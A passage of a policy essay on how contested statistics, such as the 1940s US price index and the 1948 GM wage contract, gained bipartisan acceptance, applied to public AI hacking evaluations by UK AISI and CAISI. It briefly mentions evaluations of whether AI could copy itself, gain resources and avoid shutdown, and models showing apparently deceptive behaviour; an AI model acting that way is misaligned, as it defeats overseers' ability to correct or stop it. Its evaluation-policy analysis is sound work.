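In his final report, in November 1944, Davis estimated that living costs had risen about 30% since January 1941, compared with 25.5% on the official index. Meany replied that the AFL had never agreed to base wages on the cost of living, because wages should rise with productivity. In February 1945 officials relied on Davis's findings when they recommended keeping the Little Steel formula. The expert review greatly narrowed the factual dispute, but it did not change the policy or satisfy the unions.

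The bureau sensibly mentioned the experts' estimate in its releases but never added it to the index, which stayed comparable from month to month. After the war, the officials who controlled wages allowed five extra points for hidden price rises when they decided which pay increases to permit. UK AISI could likewise publish its measured hacking scores alongside outside experts' estimate of how far the scores understate what models can do. Legislators could then decide whether to allow for the difference.

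Mitchell's committee made one explicit recommendation, to change the index's name. The index priced a fixed list of goods, so it could not show that a family that moved to Detroit and ate in canteens might spend far more even if no price changed. In 1945 the name changed from "cost of living" to "Consumers' Price Index for Moderate Income Families in Large Cities". Perkins had opposed the change because she thought a new name would not make critics like the index any better.

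### The General Motors contract of 1948

In May 1948 General Motors and the United Automobile Workers signed a two-year contract that tied pay to the index. Time reported that workers received 11 cents an hour more at once, 8 of them to make up for past inflation, and would get another 3 cents after a year. Pay would also rise or fall with the index every quarter, by one cent for each 1.14 points. Between April and July 1948 the index rose 4.4 points, from 169.3 to 173.7. That covered three full 1.14-point steps, so workers received 3 cents.

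Prices then fell, and in March 1949 General Motors cut pay by 2 cents an hour under the same clause. The union accepted the cut, and the index now had more authority with the auto workers than any expert report had given it.

Ewan Clague, who became commissioner of the bureau in 1946, set up one advisory committee of union specialists and another of business specialists. *Ewan Clague*, the next chapter of Goldberg and Moye's history, records his later suggestion that these committees had given both sides enough confidence to use the index. This is plausible, because the committees let each side's economists question the bureau's methods regularly. But Clague was praising his own reform, and other things had changed too. Many goods that had disappeared during the war were back in the shops, which removed some of the hidden price rises. Thomas had also lost the union's presidency to Walter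 Reuther, who, unlike Thomas, could accept the index without disowning his own report.

The terms of the contract probably mattered more. During the war the government had used the index to hold wages down, whether or not the unions agreed. In 1948 the union negotiated the formula itself and could abandon it when the contract ran out. The contract also dealt separately with Meany's argument about productivity. *Sure Principles Midst Uncertainties* (El-Messidi, 1976), a history of the agreement, explains that workers would get regular raises based on long-run growth in output per hour, whatever happened to prices. The union could therefore accept the index as a measure of inflation without conceding that inflation alone determined fair pay.

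The two sides did not have to believe the index was perfect or agree on who had caused the inflation. A one-point error would have changed wages by about a cent an hour, whereas the union's last big strike at General Motors had lasted 113 days. Each side would have refused an index calculated by the other.

Once the contract depended on the index, the index became harder to undermine. A budget cut by Congress in 1947 had forced the bureau to dismiss about 700 of its 1,700 employees. The following year the contract saved it from another large cut. When the Korean War set off more inflation in 1950, the bureau asked both advisory committees how to revise the index. The business advisers wanted to link the new series to the old one as of January 1950, the labour advisers wanted June, and the bureau chose January. The auto workers kept using the official figures, although another union, the United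 Electrical Workers, published a rival index in 1951.

AI scores could gain authority in the same way, through private contracts. A hospital and its insurer might agree that the premium will rise by a set amount if UK AISI's score for AI hacking ability passes a certain level. If the contract also gives the hospital a discount for better defences, the hospital can agree to it without accepting that the score alone determines its risk.

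### The science court

General Motors and the union were arguing about money, which they could divide. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, was concerned with disputes in which experts disagreed about the evidence. He thought scientists who advised governments often mixed their findings with their politics. From 1967 he proposed a "science court", in which opposing experts would argue factual questions in public before neutral scientists.

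A presidential advisory group recommended a trial of the idea, as *Advisory group recommends test of science court* reported in *Physics Today*, and Kantrowitz led a task force to design it. Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz (1976), in *The Science Court Experiment*, published the procedure:

1. Each side appoints a case manager, who lists the factual claims on which its argument depends.
2. The other side accepts or challenges each claim. Accepted claims go straight onto a public list of agreed facts.
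3. A referee helps the two sides to reword the challenged claims, in case they disagree less than they think.
4. Experts testify about the remaining claims and cross-examine each other. The judges are scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the result.
5. The judges publish what they think the evidence shows and how uncertain it is. They make no policy recommendation, and their findings have no legal force.

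Suppose Reed and Marsh tried this. Reed might list the claim that GPT-6 Astra took over UK AISI's simulated company network in every run it completed, and Marsh would probably accept it. He would challenge her next claim, that a criminal gang could do the same to a hospital's network. The referee might get them to agree on a narrower claim about a hospital where no staff are watching the network. The judges would then hear evidence only about whether human defenders make a difference.

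The closest thing to a real test of this approach was in Minnesota, where two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line across the west of the state and farmers along the route opposed it. The farmers began with public hearings and lawsuits and turned to more confrontational methods when those failed, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020). In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered them a science court to examine the line's effects on health and safety.

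The two sides could not agree on the terms. The farmers wanted construction to stop while the science court sat, and they wanted the court to consider whether the state needed the line at all. The utilities would not stop building. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* includes a December 1977 newsletter in which protesters were still calling for both a moratorium and a science court. The court never met, the utilities finished the line, and protesters toppled some of its towers. Alice Tripp, one of the farmers, recalls in *Farmers Topple Towers* (1980) that she and the physicist Mike Casper challenged Perpich in the 1978 Democratic primary and won 20% of the vote.

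Casper had already criticised the science court in print, partly because it treated political disputes as technical ones. The Minnesota dispute partly supported his criticism. A ruling on electric fields would not have settled whether farmers should lose land so that other people could have electricity. Even the question of safety involved a value judgement. If the evidence had shown a small chance of harm to cattle, the two sides could still have disagreed about whether the utilities had to prove the line was safe or the farmers had to prove it was dangerous.

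Kantrowitz's procedure deals with part of this objection. The judges can report the probability of harm and let politicians decide whether that counts as safe. But the judges must first decide which facts to examine, and in Minnesota that was what the two sides were fighting over. A science court should therefore let each side submit questions, including ones the other side considers irrelevant.

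The first three steps are probably the most useful and the cheapest. They produce a list of facts that opponents have accepted under their own names, and they need no judges. The hearing is riskier because it favours the skilled debaters Goldman warned about. A parliamentary committee could ask Reed and Marsh for such a list before calling any witnesses.

### When people agree on the facts

People who accept an unwelcome fact can still avoid its political consequences. *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan‐Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) reports four randomised experiments in different countries on how people respond to economic news. Strong partisans corrected their beliefs about the economy when the evidence was clear. But they also changed their minds about who was responsible, crediting their own party with good results and blaming others for bad ones. Some questions were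 open-ended, so participants had to supply their own explanations.

Partisans sometimes do not accept the fact itself. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment that assigned people to teams at random. Participants accepted information less readily when it was bad for their team, even though they had joined it only when the experiment began. The two results are compatible if people resist a fact until the evidence is too clear to deny, then argue about who is responsible. Marsh might accept that models can break into hospitals but blame the hospitals for using old software.

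There are obstacles besides partisanship. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises a 2024 report on an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The "concerned" group were specialists in the subject, and their median estimate was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and their median was 0.12%.

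The two groups worked together in April and May 2023. They looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups said in advance that the answer would affect their views, and an official record could supply it.

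The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. This is an average over the possible answers. For instance, if a positive finding had a one-in-four chance and would narrow the gap by four points, and a negative one would leave it unchanged, the expected narrowing would be one point. Discussion did not help much either, as neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project. The journalist Dylan Matthews pointed out that if the participants had merely lacked information, so much exposure to opposing arguments should have moved them further.

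The groups disagreed much more about the distant future than about the next few years. Both thought very powerful AI was likely by 2100, but they differed over how quickly it would come, whether it would develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be to wipe out humanity. A test in 2029 can provide only indirect evidence about these questions. When the institute asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and large falls in population, the median estimates were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

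The study was small, and its participants were not typical voters or politicians. The key question was also loosely worded. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether a model would qualify if it could restart copies of itself after a shutdown, or only if it could break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. If the two groups had different tests in mind, they might have argued about whether a positive finding counted.

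Another pair of opponents had more success by looking for what they already agreed on. In April 2025 one group published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research and then transforms the world very quickly. The same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology", which expects gradual change over decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the first camp, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views, or even to understand one while committed to the other.

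That November, authors from both camps co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that models would probably soon reach the top of most existing tests but might still fail at ordinary tasks. They also agreed that governments should build the capacity to track AI and that developers should be open to outside audits.

Both camps expected the same test scores and still disagreed about whether the world would change within a decade, so scores can settle little of their dispute. They would learn more from measurements of what they disagree about, such as how fast hospitals adopt a new model or how much of a developer's research AI does without help. Their support for government tracking is more encouraging than their agreement about scores, because it shows that people can want the same official record even when each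 side expects it to prove the other wrong.

### Agreeing on the response before the test

General Motors and the union decided how they would respond to a price rise before they knew whether there would be one. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a similar approach to AI. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and should delay the model if necessary. This lets people agree on the response while disagreeing about whether it will ever be needed. Marsh, for example, gives up very little by promising to act on a result he considers impossible.

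AI companies made promises of this kind at a 2024 summit in Seoul. According to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set beforehand. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own models, which is like letting General Motors calculate the price index.

Reed and Marsh could do better by using an official test. Marsh's main doubt is whether a model could break into a hospital that people are defending, so suppose UK AISI builds a simulated hospital network and hires security staff to protect it. Before any model takes the test, the two of them agree on a law:

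> If a model takes control of the test hospital in at least 10 of 20 runs, its developer may supply it only to approved security teams for the first 90 days. If no model has done so by the end of 2028, the testing requirement ends.

Reed would have to give up the tests if models kept failing, and Marsh would have to accept a restriction if one succeeded. Both should also accept in advance that luck will affect the result. A model that would succeed 40% of the time in the long run has about a 24% chance of reaching 10 successes in 20 runs, and one that would succeed 60% of the time has about a 13% chance of falling short of 10. More runs would make both errors less likely, but human defenders are expensive.

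Now suppose a model succeeds 12 times.

**Someone redefines the threshold.** Marsh might say that half was always too low and propose 16 successes. European governments did something similar with their limit on budget deficits, 3% of GDP. By 2003 the official figures showed that France and Germany were over the limit, and nobody seriously disputed them. But the governments responsible for enforcing the limit included those two, and the EU's finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure. In 2005 governments loosened the rules, although Germany had been their strongest supporter.

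Reed and Marsh can make this harder by putting the number in the law and stating that any change applies only to models tested at least a year later. Changing the number would then not help Marsh with the model that had just succeeded. They should still schedule reviews, because there can be good reasons to change a threshold, such as a general improvement in hospitals' defences. Parliament could still repeal the law, but its members would have to vote in public to release a model that had just failed a test they had chosen.

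If a threshold is vague, people can deny that it has been crossed without having to redefine it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples of conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI showing "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". It argues that models have since met or nearly met these conditions and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody made that commitment, but if a company had, it could have replied that its model only looked deceptive. A threshold of "ten of 20 runs" leaves much less room for that argument.

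**Someone disputes the test.** Marsh might accept the threshold but say that the defenders were inexperienced, or that a badly configured router helped the model, as one did in UK AISI's Zero Energy test. He could be right, so the law should let him object, but not indefinitely.

The two sides can borrow the first steps of the science court. Before the test, each side's experts inspect the network and the defenders' qualifications, and sign a list of what they accept. Afterwards, either side has two weeks to report a fault that the experts could not reasonably have found earlier. Each side chooses one reviewer, those two choose a third, and the three decide whether the fault could have changed the result. If it could, the institute fixes it and repeats all 20 runs, and the second result stands. The restriction stays in force meanwhile, so a developer cannot gain time by complaining.

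Reed and Marsh should close a gap left by the 1948 agreement, which did not provide for revisions to the index it used, although the bureau was bound to make them. After the 1951 revision, the bureau had to keep the old series going for about two years because existing contracts used it. A law that refers only to "UK AISI's hospital test" would have the same problem as soon as the institute improved the test. The law should name the version and say how many models must take both versions before the new one replaces the old.

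## Finding out whether both sides accept the record

A law like the one Reed and Marsh wrote will last only while both their parties accept the institute's results. Pollsters can ask voters whether they accept them, and anyone can watch how politicians, companies and critics use the figures. Polls are more common, but the average that newspapers usually quote can stay the same even when the party that trusted the results more becomes the one that trusts them less.

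### An average that hid a reversal

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, regularly asks Americans how much they trust information about the government from various sources. For *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), it surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August, with funding from USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data. The table shows the share of people who had at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies.

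| Year | President | Republicans | Democrats | All adults | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Trump | 48% | 56% | 50% | Democrats 8 points higher |
| 2024 | Biden | 26% | 72% | 48% | Democrats 46 points higher |
| 2026 | Trump | 49% | 41% | 44% | Republicans 8 points higher |

Between 2024 and 2026 the average fell by 4 points, which could be chance in samples of this size, but Republican trust rose by 23 points and Democratic trust fell by 31. (AP-NORC's chart gives changes of 22 and 30 points, probably because AP-NORC rounded after subtracting.) The Democrats' 46-point lead became an 8-point deficit, a 54-point swing that the average doesn't show.

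The size of the gap can mislead as well, since it was 8 points in both 2020 and 2026. It is also less certain than it looks. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders (2026), in *Six in 10 Americans don’t trust what the federal government tells them*, give margins of error of 6.4 points for Republicans and 6.0 for Democrats. The margin for the difference between two separate groups is larger than either:

√(6.4² + 6.0²) ≈ 8.8 points

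The 2026 poll therefore can't show that Republicans trusted the agencies more than Democrats did. If the margins of error in 2024 were similar, the swing has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a 54-point swing is far too large to be chance.

A small gap can also mean that both parties distrust a source equally. Vaccination advice was the only topic in the poll without a substantial party divide, and about six in ten Republicans, Democrats and independents had little or no trust in what the government told them about it.

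The choice of cut-off matters too. The share of Republicans with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust in agencies rose only from 8% to 9%, so nearly all the Republican gain was in moderate trust. Among Democrats, strong trust fell from 30% to 12%. Among all adults it fell from 18% to 11%, the largest drop for any of 15 sources, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026). A summary slide in the main report wrongly describes the 49% of Republicans as having strong trust, but the AP-NORC press release (2026) labels the figure correctly.

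A record has authority only if both sides use it, so a founder should look first at trust in the agencies among the less trusting party. That figure was 48% in 2020, 26% in 2024 and 41% in 2026. By that measure the agencies are better placed than in 2024, although average trust fell. But the improvement came with a change of president and may disappear with the next one, so a founder also needs to know whether trust lasts through a change of government.

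### Trust in agencies and trust in statistics

General trust in government shifts with the president's party. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology*, 33% of liberal Democrats and 7% of conservative Republicans trusted the federal government to do what is right in May 2024. By September 2025, the figures were 5% and 26%.

Trust in official statistics seems to depend less on who is president. The polling company SSRS asked Americans whether they tended to trust federal statistics, giving the unemployment rate, the population count and obesity figures as examples. In June 2025, 53% said they did, including 56% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats (SSRS, 2025). In March 2026, the overall share was 47%, a drop slightly larger than chance would easily explain (SSRS, 2026). Republicans (53%) and Democrats (50%) were still close, and trust had fallen most among independents,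 from 47% to 39%.

Both SSRS surveys took place under Trump, so they can't show what happens when the presidency changes hands. But in the March survey, 69% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the federal government, a gap of 37 points, while the gap among the same respondents was only 3 points on the government's statistics.

One likely reason is that the phrase "federal agencies" makes people think of the ones that carry out the president's policies. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in one year favourable views of the Justice Department rose by 18 points among Republicans and fell by 27 among Democrats. The unemployment rate comes from career staff, whom people suspect less. In the AP-NORC poll, 55% thought the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence on federal information, but only 26% thought the same of agency employees'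 beliefs.

Two other survey series complicate these findings. Since June 2025, NORC has surveyed Americans for the American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025), using almost the same trust question as SSRS. In early 2026, YouGov asked about economic data that the federal government reports.

| Survey | Date | Republicans who trust the figures | Democrats who trust the figures | Party gap |
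|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRS | June 2025 | 56% | 57% | Democrats 1 point higher |
| American Statistical Association | June 2025 | 47% | 69% | Democrats 22 points higher |
| American Statistical Association | September 2025 | 46% | 63% | Democrats 17 points higher |
| YouGov | February to March 2026 | 67% | 22% | Republicans 45 points higher |
| SSRS | March 2026 | 53% | 50% | Republicans 3 points higher |

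In June 2025, SSRS found a partisan gap of 1 point and NORC found one of 22 points with nearly identical questions, a difference that chance alone is unlikely to explain. NORC counts people who merely lean towards a party as members of it, and SSRS may not. The introduction to NORC's questionnaire, *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026), also mentions crime and inflation. Low participation may add to the difference. The American Statistical Association's *AmeriSpeak Panel Study of Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026) gives response rates of about 3%, and people who take part may think better of statistics than those who refuse.

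NORC's average has changed little. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* puts it at 51% in September 2026, compared with 48% to 51% between December and April. The association has revised the June 2025 figure from 57% to 55% and does not consider the fall since that month statistically significant.

YouGov found a gap of 45 points, and about three weeks later SSRS found a gap of 3 points. YouGov's respondents volunteered for its panel, whereas SSRS recruits from randomly chosen addresses, but the difference in wording probably matters more. SSRS asked about "federal statistics", while YouGov's question combined the government and the economy. Voters judge presidents on the economy, so some people may have answered YouGov's question to show their party loyalty.

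Loyalty may not be the whole explanation. In YouGov's survey, 54% of Democrats still trusted the government's economic data in March 2025, two months into Trump's term. A year later, under the same president, 22% did. In between, Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A Democrat who lost trust after that may have been reacting sensibly to new evidence about political pressure.

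The evidence therefore modestly supports the idea that people judge a familiar statistic more independently than they judge an agency. An AI institute shouldn't count on this advantage. It would probably lose some of it whenever a minister announced its scores, because that would remind voters whose government had produced them.

### Asking which way the figures err

Asking people whether they trust a figure does not show whether they think it is too high or too low. YouGov also asked that about the government's figures.

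| Official figure | Republicans who think it is too low | Democrats who think it is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 26% | 62% |
| Inflation rate | 28% | 59% |
| Number of Covid-19 deaths | 25% | 57% |
| Ocean temperatures | 11% | 42% |

Low unemployment and inflation figures make the president look good, so Democrats may suspect the Trump administration of hiding bad news. That explanation works less well for Covid deaths, which occurred under both Trump and Biden. Each party's suspicions about the death count match what it has long said about the pandemic. Among Republicans, 38% thought the count was too high, compared with 13% of Democrats.

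People in both parties share some suspicions. Among all adults, 44% thought the reported unemployment rate was lower than the true rate, and 6% thought it was higher. Some of the 44% may have been thinking of people who have given up looking for work, whom the headline rate excludes. YouGov's *Does the public believe in government statistics?* (2017) suggested that confusion about this definition contributed to similar doubts nine years earlier. A clearer explanation could help people confused by the definition, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks the president changed the number.

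An AI institute could ask the same question about its hacking scores. Suppose 60% of Reed's party and 60% of Marsh's distrust them. If Reed's voters think the scores are too low because developers have influenced the institute, and Marsh's think they are too high because the institute wants a bigger budget, the institute has two problems. It could publish its dealings with developers for Reed's voters, and let reviewers chosen by Marsh's party check how difficult the tasks are. If both parties think the scores are too low, they may have heard the institute's warning that it probably underestimates what models can do.

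### What surveys have asked about testing AI

Existing surveys give some idea of whom people would believe about AI. Gallup found in 2025 that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems, more than wanted the government or the developers to do it. In an AP-NORC poll, 49% of people said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it, and 39% said the same of an academic institution. Only 19% said so of federal agencies, down from 29% in 2024, and 13% of a business. A public institute would therefore probably gain credibility by letting university scientists check its work and put their names to the result.

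The public's preference for outsiders has limits. Napolitan News Service's *Just 12% Trust Government Statistics Over Private Sector* (2026) reports that 58% of American voters, including 58% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats, would believe private economic statistics over the government's. But the private sector ranges from university spin-offs to banks with shares to sell. In AI it includes the developers, and few people may want OpenAI to be the final judge of its own models.

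Trust in governments to regulate AI varies by party and by country. Pew found in 2025 that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to do so, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These differences are a reason for countries to test models jointly, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. In Britain, a 2025 survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 88% of people thought it important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a dangerous AI product, but someone can want the government to have that power without believing its test scores.

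None of these surveys asked about a published evaluation. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample whether they believe UK AISI's figure of 50% success on apprentice-level hacking tasks, or CAISI's finding of an eight-month lag. Asking about the institutes by name alone would not help much, because most people would not know them. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2025) found that half of Americans rated the Bureau of Labor Statistics neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy or had no opinion, although the bureau is about 140 years old and its figures are in the news every month. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), conducted after the commissioner's dismissal, found that the share calling it untrustworthy had risen only from 17% to 21%.

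A better survey would show people one real result and a sentence on how the institute got it, then ask whether they think the result is too high, too low or about right. The institute should publish the answers by party. To measure a party gap to within 5 points, the survey would need about 1,000 people from each party, while national polls usually have 400 or fewer from each.

The institute should also survey the people who would use the scores, such as insurers, hospital security managers and committee staff, because a national sample will include hardly any of them and their opinions may be quite different. In NORC's *Understanding Federal Data Use to Inform Investments in Federal Statistics* (2026), 73% of people who used federal data at least quarterly tended to trust federal statistics, compared with 51% of everyone else. People who already distrust the data have less reason to use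 it, so this gap doesn't prove that using the data creates trust.

The easiest mistake is to run the first survey too late. Without a survey from before an election, nobody can tell afterwards whether trust in the government's AI measurements shifted according to which party won. An American institute should therefore run its first survey well before January 2029, when the presidency can next change hands.

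### Watching what people do with the figures

It costs a voter nothing to tell a pollster that she trusts a figure. A politician who concedes a point because of a figure gives something up, which makes the concession better evidence. Three kinds of conduct are worth recording:

- **Opponents quote the figure when it hurts their case.** The auto workers' union accepted a pay cut in 1949 because the price index had fallen.
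- **Laws and contracts depend on it.** People who have tied money or legal duties to a figure have a reason to keep it accurate.
- **Critics ask for corrections and keep using the series.** An independent series is compatible with acceptance if people use it to check the official one, as Alberto Cavallo's price index did outside Argentina. It is a bad sign when one side quotes only its own figures, as the American unions did in 1944.

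Researchers could measure the first of these from transcripts of parliamentary debates, by counting how often politicians accept an unwelcome score when someone confronts them with it. Accepting the score but disputing what it means would count as acceptance. Suppose each party is confronted 20 times in a year, and Reed's party accepts the score 15 times while Marsh's accepts it 5 times. The average acceptance rate is 50%, but the useful figure is again the lower one, Marsh's 25%.

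**Quoting unwelcome results.** Nobody appears to have counted how often politicians quote unwelcome results from UK AISI or CAISI. In the best-known examples, politicians quoted results that helped them. Andy Burnham, Britain's Labour prime minister, used UK AISI's letter to argue for an international agreement, and Howard Lutnick used the joint test of Kimi K3 to praise American developers. Both would probably have been less eager to quote the opposite result.

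Better evidence would be politicians accepting findings that are awkward for their own positions. Lutnick could acknowledge CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro usually cost less to run than a comparable American model. Bernie Sanders could acknowledge that CAISI found a Chinese model only about four months behind in hacking, which makes the pause he proposes look riskier. In Britain, a Conservative opponent of Burnham's agreement could accept the institute's results for GPT-6.2 Astra and argue that they call for better defences instead.

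Developers have done more than politicians to show that they accept the record. OpenAI and Anthropic published weaknesses that UK AISI had found in their models, when they could have fixed the weaknesses quietly. This is fairly good evidence that they take the institute's work seriously, but it is weaker than a concession from a political opponent, because reporting outside tests also makes a developer look careful.

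**Laws and contracts.** No law in either country seems to depend on a score from UK AISI or CAISI. Executive Order 14409 called for a new classified test instead of using CAISI's. Members of Congress who want stricter rules have also passed over CAISI. The Hawley-Blumenthal and Sanders-Casar bills would both give the work to other departments, though this may be because the sponsors wanted a body with stronger powers, not because they doubted CAISI's results.

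The CAISI bill attaches no consequences to any score, so the House science committee's unanimous vote for it doesn't show that both parties would believe a score that hurt them. An insurer or a bank might already use UK AISI's results to price contracts without telling anyone. The institute could find out by asking the companies that download its reports.

**Corrections and rivals.** Brand and Lambert's criticism of CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is the closest thing to a request for a correction, and CAISI does not seem to have answered it. People who prefer a smaller gap can cite another figure, as China Daily did with Arena's votes. The most serious rival to CAISI's public series is the American government's classified test, because officials with access to it no longer need the public series.

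The argument over that test produced one encouraging sign. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Adam Thierer, who disagree about regulation, both objected when the White House kept its testing framework private, and Congress asked why CAISI's reports had stopped. These complaints suggest that they expect official testing to be useful. But they were asking to see the rules and the results, and nobody can know whether they would accept an unwelcome score until the government publishes one.

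UK AISI is in a better position to find out, because it is still publishing. It could keep a public log of every correction request, with its reply and any change it made. If critics from both parties used the log and kept quoting the scores, that would be stronger evidence of acceptance than any of the polls.
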